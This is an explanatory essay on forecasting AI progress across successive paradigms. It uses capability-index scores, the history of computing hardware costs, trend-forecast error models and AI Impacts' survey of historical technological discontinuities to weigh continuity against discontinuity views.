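# Continuity and discontinuity in forecasting successive AI paradigms

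## The question and its terms

The field of artificial intelligence (AI) dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and researchers have since pursued it with several very different families of methods. The early programs manipulated symbols according to hand-written rules. Expert systems, which companies bought in large numbers in the 1980s, stored specialists' knowledge as long lists of if-then rules. Neural networks instead learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of numerical connections. Large language models are neural networks that learn by predicting text on an enormous scale. Since 2024 developers have also built reasoning models, which are language models trained with rewards for good answers to work through a problem at length before replying. Forecasts accompanied each family, and many were badly wrong, some too high and some too low. A forecaster therefore has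 to decide how much the record of one family reveals about the next.

In 2024, forecasters had to decide in practice whether to extend the existing trend or treat reasoning models as something new with their own rate of improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single estimate of a model's capability. In June 2024, the top-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, including o1-mini, which scored 136.6. Models without reasoning training were improving by about 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point gain was more than a year of progress at that rate.

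The old line, run forward from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives about 137 for August 2025. In that month OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150. Choosing another old slope does not rescue the line. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, roughly 8 points a year before April 2024, gives 139, and the pace between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives only 133. But a forecaster who started afresh had troubles too. By December 2024 there were two record-setting reasoning models to draw a line through, o1-mini and the full o1 at 142.7, and that line reaches about 157 by August 2025, which is 7 points too high. With so much uncertainty in both scores it was hardly a line at all: the ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals allow anything from 11 to 41 points a year. (Nobody in 2024 had these exact numbers, since the scale takes GPT-5 as one of its two fixed points. The comparison of slopes survives that.)

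### Two views of the trend

On the continuity view, progress follows one trajectory across successive families of methods, so the long-run trend is the best forecast. The argument is that individual methods may improve unevenly and be replaced, but the conditions behind progress are steadier: computing power gets cheaper, money and researchers keep arriving, and people whose favourite technique has stopped improving look for another. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the boldest version of this argument around the turn of the century, when he claimed that whenever a technology nears a barrier, people will invent a new one that gets past it. If he was right, new methods keep the trend going, and a forecaster who extends the trend has already allowed for them without knowing what they will be. A more defensive argument is that inventors announce breakthroughs far more often than the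 trend changes, so a forecaster who starts afresh at every announcement will often be misled.

The discontinuity view is that each family of methods has its own rate of progress and its own ceiling, so a forecaster must judge it afresh. A trend line reflects some underlying cause, and once that cause is gone there is no reason to trust the line. Engineers improved expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing more rules, whereas developers improve language models largely by adding data and computing power. On this view, there is no reason to expect these activities to produce progress at the same speed or to stop working at the same level of performance. The same reasoning applies to failures, so it was a mistake to expect little of language models because expert systems had disappointed. The view does not imply that AI is about to speed up, since a new method may progress more slowly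 than the old one.

A broader version of the dispute concerns AI as a whole. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, contrasts AI as a successor to steam, electricity and computing with AI as a rupture, in which systems improve themselves faster than institutions can respond. He proposes a "forecastability test", under which AI remains in the continuous regime while simple scaling models keep predicting performance, and abrupt failures across many domains would count in favour of rupture. The test is sensible, but 2024 fits neither outcome. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted later results on three of four measures, while a single line did best on the fourth. On most measures, then, the old line stopped predicting results, but a new line with a different slope made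 forecasting possible again.

The two views disagree about whether the rate of AI progress is set by something that outlasts any one family of methods. If progress comes mostly from cheap computing power, the continuity view should usually be right, but if it comes mostly from the particular technique, that view should be wrong whenever the technique changes.

### Paradigms and trajectories

The usual word for such a family is "paradigm", which comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn meant, roughly, the concepts and experimental practices that a scientific community shares. Most scientists spend their careers on what he called normal science, working on puzzles within that framework. When they find phenomena that the framework cannot accommodate, they may eventually adopt another, which is a paradigm shift. *Technological Paradigms and the Measurement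 of Innovation*, which applies the idea to products, attributes to Kuhnian philosophy the view that progress "only happens through successive and abrupt shifts". That seems to overstate Kuhn's position, because normal science also makes progress. The difference matters for forecasting because steady improvement within a paradigm is what people extrapolate.

The economist Giovanni Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, extended the word "paradigm" to technology and distinguished paradigms from trajectories. A technological paradigm is a model of the technology together with the problems that the model poses. For the microprocessor, these are the basic chip and the standing tasks of making it smaller and more powerful. A trajectory is the path that improvement takes as engineers work on those tasks.

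Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, argued that each body of knowledge shapes and limits the speed and direction of technical change, whatever the market rewards. Patterns of technical change should therefore stay regular under different prices and break when the underlying knowledge changes radically. Their example is the aeroplane, which engineers have improved along a few stable dimensions such as wing loading, take-off weight, speed and range. The regularity arises because engineers learn by searching close to the techniques they already use and building on problems they have already solved.

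Dosi's theory supports extrapolating trends within a paradigm but counts against extrapolating them from one paradigm to the next. It leans towards the discontinuity view but does not settle the matter, because it deals with one trajectory at a time, and a series of separate trajectories might still add up to a smooth curve. According to the STEPS Centre's summary of *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi offered no mathematical model for predicting a particular paradigm, and he allowed that the likeness between science and technology might be tenuous.

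For AI, a workable definition of a paradigm is a family of methods that shares a core technique and a way of improving it. Reasoning models are hard to classify because they use the same core technique as earlier language models, but developers improve them in a new way. That new way combines several changes, which Epoch AI points out do not coincide exactly: over the same few months, developers spent more computing power on each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and had models write out their reasoning. The boundary between paradigms has to be based on the methods, and preferably set before anyone looks at the scores. Drawing it wherever the curve of scores bends would make the discontinuity view true by definition.

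### Jumps and slope changes

The performance of a single technology often follows an S-curve. Progress is slow while a few people work out the basics, fast once they know what to improve and others join in, and slow again as the method nears its limit. If a new technology takes over in time, the best performance available at each date forms a curve called the envelope, which can keep rising even though each S-curve eventually flattens. The continuity view is a claim about the envelope, so evidence that one method has reached its limit does not refute it. A smooth envelope also does not show that the next method will be as good as the last.

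A new paradigm can break a trend in two ways. It can cause a jump, a sudden one-off rise in level, or a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising by 6 points a year. If a new method adds 8 points at once and progress then continues at 6 points a year, that is a jump. If there is no sudden gain but the rate rises to 14 points a year, that is a slope change.

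| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 106 | 112 | 130 |
| Jump of 8, old slope | 100 | 114 | 120 | 138 |
| No jump, slope of 14 | 100 | 114 | 128 | 170 |

The two worlds have the same score after one year but are 32 points apart after five. The jump only moved the old schedule forward by sixteen months, whereas the slope change opened a gap that keeps growing.

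Real breaks can combine a jump in level with a change in slope, as the one in 2024 did. A forecaster in December 2024 who treated o1 as a jump and assumed a return to 6 points a year afterward would have predicted 146 or 147 for August 2025. That is closer to GPT-5's 150 than either of the forecasts above. The same forecast for April 2026 would have been about 151, but OpenAI's best model that month scored nearly 162. When a forecast has the level right, an error in its slope can go unnoticed for a good while.

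This makes early detection difficult. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. Frequent measurements would help, but annual measurements of the level alone could not distinguish the table's two worlds until the second year.

### Capability and effect

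Capability is what a system can do when tested. Effect is what changes in work, output or society because people use it. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of new technology, gives an example of the difference. Dentists did not mind software that finds cavities in X-rays, but its accuracy did not sell it to them, so a test of cavity detection would not have revealed its appeal. One supplier, VideaHealth, succeeded after learning that dentists liked being able to show its coloured overlays to patients, who often left with a diagnosis and no treatment.

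Expert forecasts show the same separation on a much larger scale. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and argue that the three may happen on different timelines. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may come from how people respond to the questions. The framing of a single definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, which would still leave most of the gap unexplained.

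A forecaster can therefore be wrong in opposite directions about the same paradigm. Suppose that in June 2024 a forecaster extended the old ECI line and also expected most firms to reorganise around language models by the following summer. GPT-5's score shows that the capability forecast was too low. If purchasing rules, staff training and settled habits were still delaying those firms, the forecast of effects was too high. A claim such as "people overestimated language models" is incomplete unless it specifies whether they overestimated capability or effects, and by what date.

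### Amara's law and its two clocks

The best-known generalisation about such errors is Amara's law, which says that people "overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was an American researcher who became president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates the wording to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, reports that the date and context are unclear and that colleagues placed the saying in the 1960s or 1970s.

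The idea predates 1978. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and one of the founders of interactive computing, wrote in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so he was not claiming it as his own. Bill Gates later used periods of two and ten years, in a version that WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, takes from the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*.

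These versions differ slightly. Licklider wrote about what people can do in a given time, which is close to capability, while Amara spoke of effects. Unlike Licklider, Amara gave no numbers of years, which makes his law hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that the long run has not yet begun.

Digitopoly reads the law as a claim about effects, which are first delayed by ordinary frictions and then accumulate in ways nobody planned. Digital music fits this well. MP3 compression worked, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted it, but there were no licences or payment systems to build a business on. An observer then could reasonably have concluded that the enthusiasts had exaggerated, but over the next two decades streaming reorganised the whole industry. The engineers were right about the capability from the start, and both the early overestimate and the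 later underestimate were about its effects.

Amara's law is ambiguous when applied to AI, which is not a fairly well-defined technology like music compression. If the technology is AI as a whole, the short run began in 1956 and ended decades ago, so a believer in the law in 2024 should have suspected that sober forecasts were too low. If each paradigm counts as a separate technology, the short run begins again with each one. Reasoning models were brand new in September 2024, so the same believer should have lowered any forecast of what they would soon change. The first reading goes with the continuity view and the second with the discontinuity view, so Amara's law cannot help anyone choose between them. On the second reading, people may also abandon a paradigm before its long run arrives, in which case the law's claim about long-run effects is never tested.

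A new paradigm might start a new trend in AI capability while the existing trend in AI's effects continues, because a firm that has already arranged contracts, data access and training for one language model can probably switch to its successor with much less trouble.

### Four questions for each case

Testing the two views on a past episode requires knowing what people forecast at the time, what the existing trend implied, what a fresh judgement of the new method would have implied, and what happened.

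The fresh judgement is the easiest of these to get wrong, because hindsight can influence it. It may use only what people could have known at the time, so a judgement made in December 2024 can use o1's results but not GPT-5's. Where possible, it should also be a number or a date, since "this is different" is compatible with almost any outcome. What happened should be assessed separately for capability and for effect. The trend is the hardest to recover for older paradigms. Epoch AI's index starts only in December 2021, and Epoch urges caution about its values before 2023, so for anything earlier the trend must come from narrower records or from extrapolations that people made at the time.

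## How computing hardware kept one trend across several technologies

The strongest evidence for the continuity view comes from computing hardware. Since the late nineteenth century, people have computed with geared calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and finally integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. These devices are physically very different, but computation per dollar kept rising through each change of technology. For decades after 1945, it grew by a large and roughly constant percentage each year.

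The best-known account of this trend is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 "famous calculators and computers" from across the twentieth century and divides them into five paradigms. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to the fifth. Kurzweil's points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected the growth rate itself to keep increasing, because better computers help engineers design the next ones and because spending on computers was rising.

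The Yale economist William Nordhaus collected much better data in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices with arithmetic by hand. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. The inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of that decline came after the mid-1940s. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Nordhaus's best estimate for the break in trend is 1944.

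After that break his rates look like this. They are logarithmic, so 45% a year means multiplying by e^0.45, or about 1.57.

| Period | Fall in cost, log % a year | Doubling time of computation per dollar | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 45 | 1.5 years | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 43 | 1.6 years | Vacuum tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–75 | 36 | 1.9 years | Transistors, first microprocessors |
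| 1975–85 | 22 | 3.2 years | Transistors, then microprocessors |
| 1985–95 | 74 | 0.9 years | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.1 years | Microprocessors |

The biggest trend break in the record came when electronics replaced mechanical calculation, so the discontinuity view would have been right in 1945. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for 1910 to 1950 probably averages some nearly flat decades with very rapid growth at the end. After 1945, though, changes of technology are hard to see in the data. The switch from tubes to transistors produced no statistically clear change in slope. The one clear acceleration, around 1985, came well into the microprocessor era, when the basic architecture was hardly changing. The rate of improvement varied more than threefold between decades, and Nordhaus could not explain the slow stretch in the 1960s and 1970s.

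A third approach measures how well technology performs a function, regardless of the device used. Koh and Magee applied it to information technology in 2006 and extended it to energy in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008). They tracked the storage, transport and transformation of information and energy over more than a hundred years. Information technology improved by 19 to 37% a year, depending on the function, and energy technology by 3 to 13%. In both fields they found no discontinuities in capability, even where one technology replaced another on a large scale, and no clear sign of saturation. These findings are hard to reconcile with a sharp break in 1944. However, the disagreement concerns the years with the worst data, and Nordhaus warns of large errors in his own estimates for the years before 1945. Progress in computing may also be unusually smooth,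 since some other technologies have jumped well above their earlier trends.

### How S-curves add up to a straight line

It is not obvious why a string of flattening curves should produce steady exponential growth. Suppose each generation of hardware improves from its predecessor's ceiling to its own, and each ceiling is r times the last. If a new generation arrives every T years, performance is r times higher after T years and r² times higher after 2T. After t years it is

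P(t) = P(0) × r^(t/T) = P(0) × e^(t × ln(r)/T)

The natural logarithm of the envelope therefore rises by ln(r)/T a year. With r = 100 and T = 10, that is 4.6/10 = 0.46 a year, so performance doubles about every 1.5 years, the same pace as in the first decade after the war.

If one generation starts five years late, with no improvement in the meantime, it only just reaches its ceiling after 15 years. Growth by then is 100-fold, whereas the straight line predicts 1,000-fold (100^1.5). In general, if each generation improves r-fold over T years, a delay of d years reduces growth by a factor of r^(d/T).

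What happens next depends on how long later generations take. If they take ten years each, as before, performance stays a factor of ten below the old trend line permanently, so the trend jumps down but keeps its slope. If every generation now takes fifteen years, the growth rate drops to 0.31 a year, the doubling time lengthens to 2.3 years and the shortfall keeps growing. In year 15, performance is exactly 100 in both cases.

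The derivation assumes that generations arrive regularly but doesn't prove that they will. Strictly, it needs only a stable ratio of ln(r) to T, so a generation that brought a thousandfold improvement over fifteen years would keep the line straight. But we can't infer r or T for the next generation from the current one's S-curve. Even the current generation's ceiling can be very hard to estimate. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, fitted an S-curve to the data Gordon Moore had when he made his prediction in 1965. The fit gave a ceiling below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 the number was about a billion.

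### Why new generations arrived on time, until they did not

One explanation is that Moore's law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because investment follows expectations. If every chip maker expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years, each will spend what it takes to keep up. Industry roadmaps also help suppliers plan for the same date.

Magee doubts that expectations set the rate of progress. He estimates that seven orders of magnitude of progress came before Moore's prediction, and that more than forty other technologies improved exponentially, at 1 to 45% a year, without anyone predicting it. He asks whether forecasting in 1965 that batteries would improve by 35% a year would have given us an electric-car battery that fits in the hand. Research spending does not seem to set the rate either. Chip makers increased theirs from $125 million in 1965 to $28 billion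 in 2004, but it stayed at 11 to 15% of revenue, so it largely followed sales. Drug companies spent more and improved by less than 1% a year on his measure. These are good arguments against the idea that expectations determine how fast a technology can improve, but weaker ones against the more modest idea that expectations keep progress steady at a feasible rate.

A trend is also more likely to continue if a rival technology is already in development. In Nordhaus's data, transistor computers appear in 1956, five years before the last vacuum-tube machine, and microprocessors appear in 1971, eight years before the last machine of the transistor stage. Each replacement therefore existed before the older technology had stopped improving.

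Finally, a "generation" consists of many smaller advances. Kurzweil mentions pipelining, caching and parallel processing, all of which raised speed without smaller transistors. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) likewise treats progress as made up of individual inventions. Progress is steadier when it depends on many inventions. If a decade's progress depends on four independent inventions, chance will typically move the count up or down by half, compared with only 5% if it depends on four hundred.

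That averaging fails if the inventions are not independent, and in the mid-2000s many of them ran into the same physical limit. Until then, a chip's power consumption depended on its area, not its number of transistors, a relationship called Dennard scaling. Engineers could therefore double the transistors without producing more heat. This stopped working around 2004, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a US National Academies report, described the engine behind forty years of progress as "now in considerable danger".

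The rates in Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) imply that computation per dollar on ordinary processors doubled every 1.5 years in 2000–2005, every 3.4 years in 2005–2015 and only every 21 years in 2015–2022. The last figure depends heavily on one of four benchmarks, on which costs rose. Without it, the doubling time is about eight years. A rival was again available in graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had designed to render video and which researchers increasingly used for machine learning from about 2010. Computation per dollar on GPUs doubled about every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years after. But GPUs suit work that splits into many parallel pieces, so they could replace ordinary processors for only some purposes.

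Coyle and Hampton call this a continuation of the long-run trend, which they say slowed only in the mid-2010s. Their scores for throughput, the number of tasks a machine completes in a given time, support that reading. However, their price series does not support it, because prices fell roughly half as fast after 2005 as before, even with GPUs included.

A forecaster in 2006 who extended Nordhaus's postwar average of 45% a year would have expected about 1,300 times as much computation per dollar by 2022. Coyle and Hampton's rates give about 8 times as much for ordinary processors and 70 times as much for GPUs. The comparison is rough, since one series covers whole computers and the other covers chips, but no plausible correction would close the gap. A forecaster who had read about the heat problem and judged the next stage afresh would still have been wrong, but would at least have expected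 growth to slow.

### Putting error bars on a trend

A trend forecast is much more useful if it comes with an estimate of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one from a simple model. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks are permanent and costs do not tend to return to an old trend line. The best forecast therefore starts from the latest observed cost and adds μ for each year ahead. The forecast that used o1's score as the new level in December 2024, and then resumed the old slope, used the same method.

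Suppose the forecaster estimates the slope from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, and it is the larger of the two at long horizons. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K from few data points. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead, 60 for ten years and 200 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it grows from about 1.5K at one year to 14K at twenty. With sixteen yearly changes instead of five, the typical ten-year error falls from 7.7K to 4.3K.

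To test this, Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they used only the preceding six years of data to forecast costs in every later year, up to twenty years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another. The model fit well after they added this tendency, with its strength chosen to match the errors. At horizons beyond eleven years, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

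Longer histories also gave better forecasts, up to sixteen years, the longest that could be tested properly. This supports the continuity view, because old data would have made the forecasts worse if slopes had changed often.

When a technology improves quickly, the trend can easily outweigh the noise. The natural logarithm of transistor cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with year-to-year noise (K) of 0.24. A ten-year forecast based on sixteen yearly changes would predict a fall of about 150-fold, with a typical error of about a factor of four after allowing for runs of good and bad years.

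There are reasons to be careful with this result. Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that had not improved, such as nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Most of their series also follow one product, such as polystyrene or memory chips, for a few decades at most. The test is therefore better evidence about extrapolating within a paradigm than from one paradigm to the next. They also note that computing has improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, so a constant slope may be a reasonable approximation only for fifty years or less.

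Experience is a popular candidate for the cause behind falling costs, since costs tend to fall as an industry's cumulative production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on cumulative production with forecasts based on time alone and found that those using production were only slightly better. Both methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

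### Did Kurzweil choose the evidence to fit?

An obvious objection to Kurzweil's chart is that he picked the machines and the measure after the fact. Machines often become famous because they were fast or cheap for their time, so a chart of famous machines tends to look tidier than the market did. It was reasonable to prefer speed per dollar, which captures every kind of design improvement, to transistor counts, but a chart of clock speeds would have gone nearly flat within a few years of his essay.

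Nordhaus reduced the risk of selecting only famous machines by including every device with adequate price and performance data, and he still found exponential improvement after 1945. He also checked whether his measure had drifted as he linked one generation's tests to the next. On a test of a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, a modern personal computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. His linked index gave 410 billion, which is close after so many links. Modern benchmarks agreed less well. For the same thirty machines over the same eleven months, one test showed performance improving by 38% a year and another by 24% a year.

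Kurzweil's forecast is the better test, because he could not have fitted it to the outcome. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, that three-dimensional circuits would take over, and that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. His formula implies that computation per dollar would grow about two-million-fold between 2000 and 2022. Coyle and Hampton's rates imply that it grew about 100-fold on ordinary processors. A buyer who switched to GPUs in 2006 would have gained perhaps 800-fold, plus any gain from the switch itself. Kurzweil had assumed that the simple arithmetic of neural networks would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculation. Even if we divide his forecast by 100 to remove that assumption, it was still more than twenty times too high. The acceleration he added to the ordinary continuity view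 did not last.

### Whether AI has a comparable measure

Nordhaus could compare an abacus with a desktop computer because both can add. Later machines were run on harder tests, but enough of them were run on both old and new tests for him to link the scores. Epoch AI's index links benchmarks for language models in a similar way. Extending it back to the 1950s would require systems from different paradigms that had attempted the same tasks, and very few exist. For example, an expert system for diagnosing infections and a program for recognising handwriting have no shared task, such as addition, on which to compare them.

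Nordhaus notes that his index misses the value of tasks that earlier machines could not do, so it probably understates progress. This omission is minor in computing because the measured growth is already enormous. It would matter more in AI, where much of the progress consists of new kinds of task, and any index based on what the early programs could do would leave most of it out.

Computation per dollar covers the whole history of AI, and several forecasters have used it to predict when machines will reach human ability. But it measures only an input to AI. Kurzweil himself wrote that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, which also depends on software. It also doesn't measure economic effects. According to Nordhaus, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so an equally fast improvement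 would have mattered more than ten times as much to the economy in 2000 as in 1945. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power does not limit productivity today, and they point instead to the skills and reorganisation that firms need to use it.

Performance on a single task comes closest to a common measure across AI paradigms. Chess programs from several paradigms have played the same game under the same rules for decades, but a chess rating doesn't measure nearly everything else that a language model can do.

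## How often technology records have jumped

Computing hardware may be a poor guide to technology in general, because its trend was unusually regular. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has collected historical records that might contain sudden leaps. The group wanted its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) to show how common such leaps are and what circumstances produce them. The answer would give forecasters a starting estimate for AI, which they could revise with evidence about AI itself.

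### How the investigators measured a jump

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggested examples of abrupt progress. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for good examples, and Google Images searches for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, the investigators looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day. They dropped many suggestions because they could not find the data. The final collection had 38 trends in about 21 areas.

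They measured each jump, which they called a discontinuity, in years. For each data point, they worked out the earlier rate of progress, treating it as linear or exponential depending on which looked right. They then calculated how long the latest gain would have taken at that rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed. A record that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend therefore does not count as a jump. They classed jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of more than a hundred as large. They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall outside any plausible continuation of it.

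The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how this works. Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship. The average speed of the fastest crossing rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, or 0.21 knots a year. The cable could deliver a 140-character message at the equivalent of 455 knots, about 441 knots faster than the 1856 record. At 0.21 knots a year, ships would have needed almost 2,090 years to gain that much speed. Subtracting the two years since the last record gives the 2,085-year jump reported in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

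The number is less reliable than it looks. The cable failed after about six weeks, and it took some 16 hours to send 98 words. Katja Grace, one of the investigation's main authors, estimates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The second cable, in 1866, was 78 times as fast as the first but counts as a smaller jump, of 1,335 years, because the first cable had already raised the earlier rate of progress to about 26 knots a year. The size of the jumps depends even more on the assumed shape of the trend. If ship speeds were growing exponentially, at 1.7% a year, the first cable was only about 200 years early and the second was 12 years early.

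*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps. The last column below shows each jump recalculated from the investigators' data, assuming the earlier trend was exponential.

| Event | Record | Years ahead of trend | Years ahead of an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 400 |
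| First transatlantic cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | 100 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 6,800 | 6,800 |
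| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | 28 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | 33 |

Another 53 events caused smaller or less robust jumps. Five caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, often by more than a hundred, but the trend was too unclear for that to mean much.

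Half of the ten fall below a century in the last column, and the transatlantic flight only just stays above it. The investigators leaned towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases, so they had reasons for the straight lines they chose. Still, the choice of curve can matter a lot. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. None of the jumps disappears under these changes, so the breaks seem real, though their sizes are uncertain.

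A ten-year threshold is also very coarse for AI. By the same arithmetic, o1-mini was a little less than one year ahead of the old trend, far too little to count. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. This rules out a jump like the telegraph's in those ratings, but smaller jumps could still have made a two-year forecast wrong.

### Penicillin and syphilis

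An invention can be important without causing a jump in the most obvious record. American companies began mass-producing penicillin between 1942 and 1944, and it quickly became the preferred treatment for syphilis. But AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no jump in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest departure from trend equalled five years of progress and came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. In June 1942 the country had only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the sharpest change, in 1944, equalled only four years of earlier progress.

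Syphilis deaths were bound to fall slowly after penicillin arrived, because many of the people who died in any given year had caught the disease long before. Peterman and Kidd's *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968–2015* gives a fatality rate before penicillin of 10% within 40 years, and late complications such as heart disease were still common in the 1950s.

The older drugs were also better than their reputation. Arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of patients who completed the course, but it took about a year and could have serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patits got through enough of it. Penicillin took about eight days. Its great advantage was that patients could tolerate the full treatment, but nobody had kept a long numerical record of tolerability. Tolerability had also improved remarkably in the previous few decades, because the arsenic drug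 Salvarsan had replaced mercury, which killed many patients, only in 1910. A forecaster in 1942 would have been right to expect great things of penicillin, but the death rate showed no sudden break.

### Why the count is not a base rate

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that any given technology will jump, because the investigators chose their cases on the basis that somebody thought they looked abrupt. The trends also overlap. Three measures of transatlantic speed account for four of the ten events in the table.

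In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had made jumps, 12 of them large. He then guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for size and robustness, which gives 4 in 50. He rounded this to about 10%.

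The guess of a third has some support. An AI Impacts investigator replied that eight of the 50 overlapped with the group's own cases, and that three of those eight showed a large, robust jump in the data. But the investigator thought the overall estimate might be too high, because some entries on the list were very broad. Robotics, for instance, covers dozens of separate records, and it would be surprising if none of them had ever jumped. The rate therefore depends on how broadly one defines a technology, and AI is an extremely broad category. Sempere raised his own estimate for AI to 30%, but admitted that he had no principled way of doing so.

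Even though the trends were selected by people looking for century-sized jumps, with a cash bounty to help them, they found no clear one in 26 of the 38. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% a decade, though trends that go back thousands of years pull that average down. These jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend. Someone extending an unfamiliar trend by ten years therefore faces a small risk of a leap on the scale of the telegraph, and the continuity view is a reasonable default.

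### What marked the trends that jumped

Jumps were most common in what the investigators called product features, qualities that are good to have but are not the main point of the product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted poor accuracy and a small shell to get that range. Engineers could probably have built a similar gun earlier if anyone had wanted one enough.

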